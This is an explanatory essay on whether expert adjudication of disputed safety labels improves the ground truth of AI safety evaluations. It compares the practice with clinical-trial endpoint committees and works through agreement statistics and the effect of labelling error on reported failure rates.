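# Does expert adjudication of contested labels improve the ground truth of AI safety evaluations?

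## What it means to adjudicate a contested safety label

Adjudication is a further review that replaces conflicting or provisional labels with one final label. People who test language models for safety use it when raters disagree about whether a model's reply was safe. Clinical researchers have used it for decades to decide whether a trial patient had the heart attack or stroke that a hospital reported. In both fields, the final label becomes ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct in their analysis.

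A safety label is contested, and needs adjudication, when raters disagree about it, as in this invented example. A user tells a chatbot that she has lost her job, that her sister no longer calls, and that everyone would manage better without her. The model answers warmly, tells her she does not have to face this alone, and gives her a crisis helpline number, but never asks whether she is thinking of ending her life. Four first-pass raters (the people who label a case before any adjudication) read the exchange separately. Two mark the reply safe because it was kind and pointed her to help, and two mark it unsafe because the model did nothing to find out how much danger she was in.

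The split is plausible. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) asked licensed clinicians to rate 90 simulated conversations using VERA-MH, a scoring guide for chatbots that talk to users at risk of suicide. The guide scores the offer of crisis resources separately from "Confirms Risk", which requires at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when the user has given cause for one. A chatbot that never asks is rated as having high potential for harm on that item, however good its helpline advice. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave half of the 90 conversations the worst rating on "Confirms Risk" for this reason. Across all items, the most common disagreement between two clinicians was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which made up 27.5% of 229 disagreements.

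### What the label is used for

Suppose a test set holds 100 conversations. The raters agree that ten of the model's replies are unsafe, and they split evenly on six more, all like the helpline conversation. The model's failure rate is 10% if an adjudicator rules those six safe and 16% if the adjudicator rules them unsafe. A second model also fails ten times but asks about intent in all six disputed conversations, so its failure rate is 10% under either ruling. The two models therefore tie if the first model's six replies are ruled safe and differ by six points if they are ruled unsafe. The ruling also affects the score of a judge model, which is a language model that labels other models' output. If the judge model flags all six replies, it has either caught six failures or raised six false alarms, depending on the ruling.

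Published evaluations use their labels in all these ways. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, labelled 37,660 replies to risky Chinese queries, reported unsafe rates between 11.06% and 28.43% for four models, and then used the same labels to audit seven judge models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from a new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o on hard self-harm and suicide conversations. Across the mental health topics that OpenAI tested, its experts reached the same verdict on a reply 71–77% of the time. Bentley and colleagues counted a case as truly unsafe when the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm". They then measured sensitivity, the share of those cases that a judge model labels unsafe, which ranged from 77.4% to 84.9% depending on the judge.

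### How an endpoint committee works

In a clinical trial, the doctors at each hospital, known as site investigators, report events in their patients. An endpoint committee, a panel of clinicians who do not know which treatment each patient received, then decides whether a reported event meets the trial's definition. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) gives two reasons for using a committee: one team should judge more consistently than many doctors at different hospitals, and blinding prevents the team from favouring a treatment.

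Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, describe the review procedure in their methods, and Held (2018), in *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?*, fills in the office work around it. Put together, the usual sequence runs like this:

1. A charter names the committee and sets the rules for its work.
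2. When a site reports a possible event, an endpoint office collects the hospital notes, heart tracings, laboratory results and scan reports, and checks that the package is complete.
3. Two experts review the package independently and decide whether the event meets the definition.
4. If they agree, the case is closed. If they disagree, it goes to the committee for discussion.
5. If the committee cannot reach consensus, its chair breaks the tie.

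The details vary between trials, and Held acknowledges that no gold standard exists for the process. In some trials, the two reviewers settle disagreements between themselves. Under the protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, staff first redact the documents, then two reviewers try to agree, and the chair gets involved only if they fail.

In the trials that Wandel and colleagues studied, the committee reviewed every death and heart failure hospitalisation that a site reported, whether or not anyone doubted it, and could add events that the sites had missed. Most safety evaluations have no comparable review. An evaluation that sends only split votes to an expert leaves unanimous labels unchanged, including any that are wrong.

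### How evaluations settle a split over a model's reply

The easiest way to settle a contested label is a majority vote. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate five items in each conversation, which gave 450 items to settle. All three agreed on 336 items, two outvoted one on 113, and all three differed on one, for which the researchers used the psychologist's rating. A majority vote can't settle a two-two split among four raters, as in the helpline conversation. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, uses five language models as voters and keeps a case only when at least four agree. A rule like that would remove the helpline conversation from the test set, along with much else that is hard to judge.

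A senior reviewer can decide instead. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, more than one annotator labelled a subset of the replies and a senior reviewer set the final labels. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement in more detail, though it tests whether an AI system answers questions about cancer patients' records correctly, not whether it is safe. Two oncologists from a group of four answered each of 500 questions and agreed on 65.2% of them. One senior haematologist reviewed the rest, after which 28.6% of the 500 entered the ground truth and 6.2% were dropped. About three in ten of the 469 answers in the ground truth therefore depended on one person's review.

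Panels spread the decision over several people. Yang and colleagues began with three judge models and sent any split to a fourth. Three safety experts then checked a sample without seeing one another's labels: 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the cases where all three models differed. The experts discussed their disagreements, and their decision overrode the models' labels. They could also leave a case as "disputed", as they did with 465 records in the final set. Those records stay in the published data but do not count towards the unsafe rate.

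In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests AI agents, three annotators labelled each sample and "calibration reviewers" settled the unresolved ones. The final labels went into a separate record and the original ones were kept, so anyone with both sets can work out what the adjudication changed.

### Reliability, validity and chance agreement

Reliability is how much repeated or independent ratings of the same case agree. Validity is how well a label captures what it is meant to capture, which here is real danger to the user. Raters trained to pass any reply that contains a helpline number would agree perfectly on the helpline conversation, but they would all be wrong if the woman was in immediate danger. Because adjudication is designed to produce a single label, the lack of disagreement afterwards is not evidence that the label is valid.

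The same caution applies to judge models. *VERA-MH* (2026), another paper on the suicide-risk benchmark, uses the term "criterion validity" for how far a judge model can replace human raters. This is reasonable to measure, but it uses the clinicians' ratings as the standard, so a mistake that the clinicians and the judge share counts as success.

Raw percentages of agreement flatter raters when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who each mark nine replies in ten safe would often agree even if they never read them. Kappa corrects for this. As *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* derives it, one takes away the agreements that chance would produce and asks what share of the remaining cases the raters agreed on:

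κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two raters and 100 replies:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 84 | 6 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 6 | 4 |

The two raters agree on 88 of the 100 replies, but each calls 90% of replies safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each rater had split the replies evenly between safe and unsafe and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.76.

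In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts and a judge model labelled 100 counselling dialogues as harmful or not. The model matched the experts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. *MHSafeEval* describes this as strong alignment, although kappa in that range is only "fair" on the usual scale. Critics object to how Cohen's original kappa estimates chance agreement, and several variants exist. Bentley and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a variant that handles more than two raters, and found 0.77 among their clinicians.

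For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from differences between raters or noise. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 model replies on five-point scales and found an overall intraclass correlation of 0.269. This means that about 27% of the variation came from differences between the replies, and the remaining 73% from rater disagreement and measurement error.

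Agreement depends heavily on the question being judged. In one of the stroke trials that Godolphin and colleagues reviewed, site investigators and adjudicators reached a kappa of 0.83 on whether a death was cardiovascular. In another, they reached only 0.31 on whether the treatment had caused a patient's adverse event, measured with a version of kappa that penalises near misses less. Judging whether a kind reply is unsafe because it fails to ask a question is probably closer to the second task.

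### Slips, missing information and different standards

The two-two split over the helpline conversation could have several causes, and an adjudicator helps more with some than with others.

A contested label may be a rater's mistake. A tired rater might miss a remark that everyone would manage better without her, or label the user's message instead of the reply. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) call such cases operational failures in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. The case for adjudication is easiest to make here, because a careful second reading should correct most of these mistakes. It won't correct all of them. Moll and colleagues examined 115 answers on which their AI system disagreed with the experts' ground truth, and found 11 where the system was right and the ground truth was wrong.

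The raters may instead have lacked information. Perhaps they saw only the last exchange, and twenty messages earlier the user had mentioned a stock of tablets, or the model had already asked about suicide and she had said no. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), on experts who annotate court cases, treats missing context as a cause of disagreement distinct from ambiguous wording. OpenAI has similarly observed of its own systems that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues pointed to facts that no transcript would supply, such as how isolated the user is and what she will do next. Seniority does not help much here, because an expert who reads the same excerpt lacks the same information. Adjudicating the case requires the rest of the conversation, if there is one.

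The hardest disagreements remain even after everyone has read everything carefully, because the raters hold different standards of what is acceptable. Among the psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed, one asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and generally passed those that avoided active harm. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a "safe" reply could fail by being cold. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish policies whose wording leaves room for interpretation from raters whose values differ, but they acknowledge that the distinction is blurry, since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing whose values it will express. An adjudicator who rules on such a case is choosing a standard. The ruling may make the labels more consistent, but whether it also makes them more valid depends on how good that standard is.

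Oesterling and colleagues object that majority voting does not distinguish between these causes of disagreement. Neither does a senior reviewer who records only a final label. A reviewer can avoid this by sorting the disagreements by kind, as the haematologist in the myeloma study did. Of the adjudicated cases, 39.2% were interchangeable or equivalent answers, 36.4% were disagreements of no clinical significance, and only 8.4% were clinically significant.

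### Why clinical trials are informative, and where they differ

Researchers have analysed many trials twice, once with the site investigators' labels and once with the committee's, to see how the committee's labels changed the effect estimate, which is the measured difference between the treatments. Wandel and colleagues did this for seven trials with 46,691 patients. Godolphin and colleagues had earlier found 15 stroke trials that allowed the comparison, and they cite a Cochrane review covering 47 trials from all areas of medicine. Trials also follow patients over time, which offers some check on the labels' validity. Wandel and colleagues could test whether patients were more likely to die after a hospitalisation that the committee had confirmed than after one it had rejected. Most AI safety tests don't allow this check because their users are simulated and have no later outcomes to track.

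Bentley and colleagues come fairly close to a double analysis of a safety evaluation. They scored GPT-4o as a judge against the clinicians' consensus, where agreement was 0.81, and against the psychologist's ratings alone, where it was 0.80. The choice of reference could make little difference because the psychologist was the lone dissenter in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits.

The main difference between the fields is that clinical trials define their events in writing. In *Alogliptin after acute coronary syndrome in patients with type 2 diabetes*, an analysis of a diabetes drug trial, a heart failure admission meant an inpatient stay or an emergency visit of more than 12 hours, with listed signs, such as breathlessness or swollen legs, and listed treatments. *Kinetics and prognostic value of heparin binding protein* required a hospital stay of at least 24 hours. A 16-hour emergency visit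 could count under the first definition but not the second, but reviewers within each trial know which rule applies. *2017 Cardiovascular and Stroke Endpoint Definitions for Clinical Trials* (Hicks, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2018) provides uniform definitions, developed with the US Food and Drug Administration, to reduce such differences between trials.

Written definitions do not end disagreement among reviewers. Hicks and colleagues describe a patient who needs a mechanical ventilator after a heart attack and then develops a fatal infection. Their rule attributes the death to the heart attack because it started the chain of events, but they still expect reviewers to disagree about such cases.

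Safety evaluations are moving in the same direction. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to desired and undesired behaviour, and Yang and colleagues tie each query to a point in an internal policy. An adjudicator using VERA-MH could settle the item about confirming risk outright for the helpline conversation, because the model never asked about risk. But Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that no universal guideline yet establishes what a chatbot must do when a user may be suicidal. Without an agreed rule, the adjudicator has to decide what a safe reply requires before deciding whether the model's reply is safe.

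## Three views of expert adjudication

Researchers disagree about whether an expert should settle contested labels. Drug regulators and many people who run clinical trials favour this practice, because blinded experts who apply one definition should remove bias and inconsistency. Other trial researchers consider it an expensive step that rarely changes a trial's conclusion. Some computer scientists and psychiatrists object to having a single final label, because they think it hides a choice between values.

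### The case for adjudicating

Supporters of adjudication point to weaknesses in first-pass labels. In *Use of endpoint adjudication to improve the quality and validity of endpoint assessment*, Seltzer and colleagues (2017) argue that site investigators are inherently biased and may report too many or too few events, and that their reports vary with local practice. A blinded committee using a single definition is meant to correct both problems.

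Cancer trials show how the bias could arise. Many of them measure how long patients live before their cancer progresses, and a doctor has to judge from scans when that has happened. A doctor who knows that a patient is taking the new drug, and hopes that it works, may wait for another scan before declaring that the tumour has grown, which makes the drug look better than it is. The doctor may also declare progression early, to end the treatment and spare the patient side effects. Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023) describe both possibilities in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials*, but they doubt that most trials need the usual remedy, blinded independent central review, in which outside radiologists read the scans without knowing the treatment.

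Regulators broadly accept the case for independent review. According to Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency recommend adjudication committees to make assessment uniform across a trial. FDA guidance describes these committees as particularly valuable when doctors know which treatment a patient is receiving, and European guidance describes them this way when endpoints are complex or partly subjective. Lian and colleagues report that both agencies often ask for results based on central review in cancer trials.

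Neither agency demands adjudication everywhere. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators, allows the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) to set up a committee "where appropriate" in certain trials. The members should normally be blinded even if the trial's doctors are not. They should also have relevant expertise, manage their conflicts of interest, follow written procedures and document their decisions.

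Some researchers, including Leonardi and colleagues (2021) in *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Clinical Event Committee–Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY*, would go further and make adjudication routine. GLASSY added a committee to part of a large trial of anti-clotting drugs in which doctors knew the treatment and had reported almost all the outcomes themselves. Leonardi and colleagues want a committee for questions that depend on a detailed definition, such as why a patient died, what type of heart attack occurred or how serious a bleed was, though they accept that none is needed to establish that a patient has died. The site investigators in their trial had the same written definitions as the committee, along with training and a telephone hotline, and still often classified events differently. This suggests that written rules alone do not make many separate raters consistent.

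They also give an example of what a trial can lose without adjudication. A study of treatment for chronic lung disease relied on electronic health records and had no formal review of events. Patients on the new treatment had fewer flare-ups, but total deaths unexpectedly rose by about 50%. Researchers could do little to investigate the rise because the trial had no standard way of determining causes of death.

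One part of Leonardi and colleagues' argument is weaker because they measured the investigators' accuracy against the committee's rulings, counting every disagreement as an investigator's error. This comparison measures how often the two disagreed but can't establish how often the committee was right. Supporters of adjudication recognise that committees can err. *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* (2015), a white paper from a meeting that the FDA co-sponsored, warns that uneven committee procedures can threaten the validity of the results.

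The argument about bias also applies to safety evaluations whose raters can tell which model wrote a reply. A company's staff might read an ambiguous answer from its new model more generously than the same answer from a rival's model. An outside expert who sees only the conversation and applies one written rule to both models has less opportunity to favor one of them.

### The case that adjudication is mostly cost

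Granger and colleagues (2008), in *Do we need to adjudicate major clinical events?*, reviewed the literature and the experience of several trials. They accept that a committee can help to apply a definition systematically, and that a blinded committee may protect a trial whose doctors know which treatment each patient received. But two of the reasons they found for adjudication have more to do with reputation than accuracy. Regulators have more confidence in adjudicated results, and clinicians are so used to adjudication that they may criticise a trial without it. They found little published research on when adjudication helps or at what cost. They conclude that nobody has shown that it helps trials determine treatment effects, and that many large, simple trials may overuse it.

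Pogue, Walter and Yusuf (2009) argue that because adjudication takes considerable effort, its supporters should demonstrate that it helps trials detect real effects. Held describes adjudication as having a key role in many large trials, and also attributes the division of opinion about it to its high cost.

The main reason to expect little benefit is that labeling errors can cancel out when two models are compared. Suppose that model A truly gives unsafe replies in 20% of test conversations and model B in 10%. The raters never flag a safe reply, but they miss one unsafe reply in five, whichever model wrote it. They would report failure rates of 16% and 8%, which are both too low, but A's rate is still twice B's. An adjudicator who found every missed failure would correct both rates without changing the ratio.

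Adjudication can also discard real events, because committees rule on documents and these are sometimes incomplete. In GLASSY, the committee could not rule on nearly 8% of suspected heart attacks, mainly because blood test results were missing. Some of those patients may well have had heart attacks that their own doctors recognised. Similarly, Lian and colleagues point out that a cancer patient's local doctor can examine them and ask about their symptoms, while the central radiologist sees little beyond the scans. In a safety evaluation, a strict rule could discard real failures. If an adjudicator counted not asking about suicide as a failure only when the user had explicitly mentioned suicide, the helpline conversation would pass even if the woman was in danger.

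Central review can also introduce bias. Once the local doctor declares that a tumour has grown, the patient's scans for the trial may stop. If the central radiologists see no growth on the last scan, they have no later ones to check. Their analysis then counts the patient as free of progression up to that scan and ignores what happened afterwards. Statisticians call this informative censoring, because the patients whose records end early are not a random group but those whose doctors thought the disease was getting worse. Lian and colleagues warn that this can make the time to progression look longer, bias the effect estimate and weaken the trial's ability to detect an effect.

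They would omit central review only from double-blind trials that use established criteria for reading scans and in which neither symptoms nor side effects are likely to reveal the treatment. In riskier trials, they would base the main result on the local doctors' readings and use central review to check it. They would also store every scan for review if doubts arose later. The equivalent for a safety evaluation would be to keep every conversation and every first-pass label.

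Lian and colleagues have an interest in the matter. All eight worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, they studied trials that Roche supported, and sponsors save money and time when regulators ask for less review. They argue in part that central review did not drive Roche's decisions about which results to submit for approval, but that is not evidence about whose readings were correct. They also acknowledge that most of the trials had planned the central review in advance, and that knowing this may have made the local doctors less biased. The close agreement they found between local and central results might therefore not hold in trials where nobody checks the local doctors' readings.

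Banook, a firm that has run adjudication committees since 2004, has the opposite interest. It advises sponsors to search for events beyond those that sites report, which would give its committees more to review. But it also suggests concentrating effort on cases whose classification is uncertain, which is close to what the sceptics want.

### The case for keeping the disagreement

Both sides in the dispute over cost assume that each case has a correct label, and they disagree about whether a committee is worth paying for to find it. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) reject that assumption for any task that involves interpreting meaning. Their list of "myths" about human labelling includes the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that more detailed guidelines help and that experts produce better labels.

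Aroyo and Welty's evidence comes from people who labelled sentences from medical texts. One sentence described patients with severe kidney failure who had received gadolinium agents and showed signs of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some people labelled the link between the agents and the disease as "cause" and others as "side effect". The official definitions of the two labels differ, but neither experts nor lay readers could tell which one the sentence expressed. An adjudicator could pick one, but the label would no longer show that the sentence was ambiguous. Aroyo and Welty do not think stricter guidelines solve the problem either. In their experience, such guidelines eliminate disagreement only by forcing people to make choices they may not believe are valid.

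Their alternative is to keep all the votes and calculate how clear each case is. They count how many people chose each label, treat the counts as a vector, and score each label by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the label's own axis. This works out as:

score for a label = votes for that label / √(sum of the squared votes for every label)

The clarity of a case is its highest score. If all four raters had called the helpline reply safe, its clarity would be 4 / √(4² + 0²), or 1. With the two-two split, it is 2 / √(2² + 2²), or 0.71, the lowest value possible with two labels. Aroyo and Welty give unclear cases less weight in both training and testing, because a system should be penalized less for errors on cases where people could not agree.

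That is sensible for medical sentences, but it could be dangerous for conversations about suicide, where an unclear case may also be a serious one. Jafari and colleagues found that their psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to suicidal users and users with psychosis. They draw nearly the opposite lesson, that high disagreement should trigger more cautious behaviour from the system or human review.

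Aroyo and Welty's case against experts also has limits. Their medical experts were no more accurate overall than the crowd (0.79 against 0.81), partly because they labelled relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not state. One sentence said only that a physician had identified "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease, but the experts labelled it as stating that one causes the other. Outside knowledge is a handicap when the task is to record what a sentence expresses, but raters of the helpline conversation need it to judge what the woman may mean by something she only hints at.

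Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, extend the argument to medicine and call their position perspectivism. In its weak version, researchers collect many people's judgements but may combine them into one label, by a vote or in a meeting where everyone can speak. An expert panel that deliberates before ruling could therefore count as perspectivist. In the strong version, researchers keep every label through training and testing.

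One of their reasons is that a majority label can poorly represent the people who made it. In a radiology study they cite, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. They also want to protect people who hold minority views or find group discussion intimidating. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025, similarly describe a "consensus trap" in which researchers treat human disagreement as technical noise.

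Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs more raters, does not fit standard machine learning methods, and makes testing harder because there is no single answer to test against. They also recognise that some dissenting labels come from error, inattention or negligence, and they leave open the question of when these can be told apart from real differences of view. This is the most serious gap in the strong version, because a rater who missed a sentence adds a vote just as a rater with a different standard does. A careful adjudicator could at least correct the first rater's mistake.

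Jafari and colleagues apply the argument to AI safety and give three reasons why adjudication would not have resolved their psychiatrists' disagreements. First, the psychiatrists had already spent 90 minutes calibrating their ratings together, and longer discussion might have produced conformity instead of better judgement. Second, their remaining differences came from their clinical philosophies. When rating whether a reply was clear about its limits, one psychiatrist gave high marks only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the model did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Adjudication, they argue, would require one of the two to abandon a defensible philosophy. Third, as one of the psychiatrists put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," and discussion can reveal a correct answer only if there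 is one.

The claim about abandoning a philosophy is too strong. Members of an endpoint committee apply the trial's definition of a heart attack even if they would record a different diagnosis in their own patients' notes. A psychiatrist could likewise apply a rule that every reply must identify the model as an AI without thinking the rule is a good one. But someone still has to choose the rule, and Jafari and colleagues are more convincing on this point. They describe combining expert ratings as a policy choice because it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk. A strict standard might stop users from relying too heavily on a chatbot but drive away people who have little other support. A looser standard might keep those people but leave some confused about the chatbot's role.

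Jafari and colleagues would keep expert evaluation, but they ask evaluators to report how far their experts agree on each aspect of a reply. They accept ordinary averaging where agreement is adequate. Otherwise, they would have experts state their clinical approach before they start and keep the ratings for each approach separate.

### Four questions on which the views part

Supporters of adjudication worry that first-pass errors favour one side, while sceptics about its cost expect similar errors on both sides. The two camps agree more than this suggests. Leonardi and colleagues and Lian and colleagues both see a particular risk of bias in trials where doctors know the treatment, and Cochrane's reviewers suggest that adjudication committees may matter most when site assessors are not blinded and misclassification is likely. In AI evaluations, hiding a model's name may not blind the raters.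 Lian and colleagues note that a drug's characteristic side effects can reveal the treatment in a blinded trial, and a model's habitual phrasing could likewise identify it. Even raters who don't know which model wrote a reply may be too lenient towards warmer replies.

**Does the evaluation need a comparison or an absolute rate?** Errors can cancel only in a comparison. *Diagnostic criteria and adjudication process both determine published event-rates* (2007), which compared two ways of finding events in a heart drug trial, states in its title that absolute rates depend on the method. A developer may be able to tolerate raters who miss a fifth of each model's failures when asking whether a new model is safer than the last one, but not when promising that fewer than 1% of replies to suicidal users are unsafe.

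**Is there a fact that experts are better at judging?** A heart attack leaves traces in the blood, so a cardiologist with the full record can be right where a less experienced doctor is wrong. Whether the chatbot in the helpline conversation should have asked about suicide depends partly on values, and senior experts have no obvious advantage in judging those. Disagreement among experts does not by itself show that a question has no factual answer. Whether a patient later attempts suicide is a fact, but one psychiatrist interviewed by Jafari and colleagues put the profession's accuracy at predicting suicide risk at only 54%.

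The ICH guideline's rules on conflicts of interest and written procedures partly address who chooses the cases and the adjudicator. Jafari and colleagues raise a problem that these rules don't address. If an evaluation consults only clinicians, its designers have already decided whose idea of a good reply counts, and patients, carers and peer support workers may have different ones. The choice of cases also matters. In GLASSY, the researchers searched the trial's records for events that investigators had not reported, so the committee could add events as well as reject them. If an AI company sends its expert only the replies that a judge model has flagged as unsafe, the expert can overturn those flags but cannot find unsafe replies that the model missed.

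## How labelling errors distort failure rates and comparisons

How much labelling errors distort a comparison between two models depends on how the errors are distributed between them. With non-differential error, raters miss the same share of failures and raise the same share of false alarms for both models. With differential error, raters make mistakes more often on one model's replies than on the other's. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe replies that raters label unsafe, and specificity is the share of truly safe replies that they label safe.

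Non-differential error, which affects the compared groups equally, can still be systematic. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* (Van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) compared one trained assessor's disability scores in a stroke trial with those of a blinded committee. The assessor gave a worse score than the committee in 7.2% of cases and a better one in 3.4%. This tendency towards worse scores was about equal in both treatment groups, and the effect estimate did not change.

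### Equal error shrinks a difference

Suppose a model truly fails in 100 of 1,000 conversations. Raters with a sensitivity of 0.80 catch 80 of those failures. If their specificity is 0.95, they also wrongly flag 45 of the 900 safe replies. They report 125 failures, a rate of 12.5% instead of 10%. For any true failure rate p:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part of the sum is the failures that raters catch and the second is their false alarms. Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

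observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity)

If the raters make errors at the same rates for two models, the final term is the same for both and drops out when one observed rate is subtracted from the other:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for perfect raters and 0 for raters whose labels are unrelated to the truth. In this example it is 0.75, so labelling error shrinks any true difference by a quarter. If J is above zero, non-differential error cannot make the worse model look better, except by chance in a small sample.

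Now add a second model that truly fails 5% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| Observed, sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95 | 12.5% | 8.75% | 3.75 points | 1.43 |
| Observed, sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 1 | 8% | 4% | 4 points | 2.0 |

A developer who had halved the failure rate would appear to have cut it by only 30%. The last two rows show that errors cancel in the ratio, as the sceptics argue, only when raters raise no false alarms.

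False alarms distort results more when failures are rare, because more of the replies are safe and can be flagged by mistake. The raters with a specificity of 0.95 would report a 5% failure rate even for a model that never failed. If the two models truly failed 1% and 0.5% of the time, the same raters would report 5.75% and about 5.4%, and the ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.07. Only about 14% of the replies they flagged for the worse model would be real failures.

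Noisy labels can also make a model look better than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above it. Applied to failure rates, the paper's formula gives a threshold of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 20% for these raters. They would overstate the failure rate of a model that fails 10% of the time, but report only 35% for a model that fails 40% of the time.

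### Unequal error can create a difference

Suppose instead that two models both truly fail 5% of the time, and that the raters know which one is their company's new model. They are more lenient with its ambiguous replies, so their specificity is 0.97 for the new model and 0.95 for the old one, while their sensitivity is 0.80 for both.

- New model: 4% real failures caught + 2.85% false alarms = 6.85%
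- Old model: 4% real failures caught + 4.75% false alarms = 8.75%

The new model appears to fail 22% less often, although its true failure rate has not improved. The whole difference comes from 19 safe replies in every 1,000 that the raters would have flagged if the old model had written them. A larger test set would make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. The new model could even be worse than the old one and still appear better. If its true failure rate were 6%, its observed rate would be 7.62%, still below the old model's 8.75%.

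Differential error can occur even when the rater has no stake in the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models mark two small language models' answers to biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but according to the labels from one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points less accurate (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3 points less). Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. A second judge also got the order wrong. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically level, both judges' labels put Gemma 3 about four or five points behind.

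### How much error changes a trial's result

Godolphin, Bath and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome assessment by central adjudicators in randomised stroke trials*, simulated both kinds of error. For differential error, they used patient data from five stroke trials, splitting one trial into three groups by severity of artery disease. They treated the committee's labels as correct and corrupted them in the treatment's favour, by deleting events from the treated group and adding events to the control group. They corrupted the labels of a further 0.1% of participants at each step, running 1,000 simulations per step, until the effect estimate differed significantly from the original.

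Where the outcome was yes or no, this took errors in between 2.1% and 6% of participants. Two trials used a six-category scale. In the larger, with 3,096 patients, it took errors in only 1.9% of them, while in the smaller, with 206, it took errors in 27.8%.

One of the yes-or-no trials compared stents with surgery for narrowed neck arteries. Its hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, was 0.94, close to no difference. About 36 wrong labels among 1,710 patients changed it to 0.54, which would look like nearly half the risk. The corrupted labels still matched the committee's for 97.9% of patients, with a kappa of 0.84. An evaluation could likewise report this much agreement between its raters and its experts and still have a badly biased comparison, if the few disagreements mostly favoured one model.

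Godolphin and colleagues invented trials to study non-differential error. The one they highlight has 5,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have an event (450 in the treatment group and 550 in the control group). The relative risk, which is the treatment group's event rate divided by the control group's, is 0.82. They removed events from both groups in proportion, so the relative risk stayed at 0.82. They had to remove 649 of the 1,000 events, or about 65%, before the result stopped being statistically significant.

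The gap between 2–6% and 65% is smaller than it looks because the percentages have different denominators. The 649 missing events affect 13% of participants, while the 36 wrong labels in the stent trial equal more than a third of its 101 events. The rest of the gap has two main causes. Every corrupted label in the real trials moved the estimate in the same direction, whereas removing events in proportion left it unchanged. The simulations of differential error also stopped when the estimate shifted, while those of non-differential error stopped when the result lost statistical significance.

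The 65% also depends on generous assumptions. The trial is large, events are common, the effect is comfortably significant at the start, and raters miss events but never raise false alarms. If the raters had the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 used above, the formula gives an expected relative risk of 0.86 instead of 0.82, so even equal error would move the estimate. Other scenarios that Godolphin and colleagues simulated, still without false alarms, were much more fragile:

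| Patients | Patients with an event | Relative risk | Missed events that removed significance | Share of events | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 649 | 65% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 0.90 | 169 | 11% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.82 | 29 | 10% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.67 | 15 | 15% | 1.5% |

A safety test with 1,000 conversations and a failure rate near 10% is closer to the bottom row than the top, so the 65% should not reassure its developers much.

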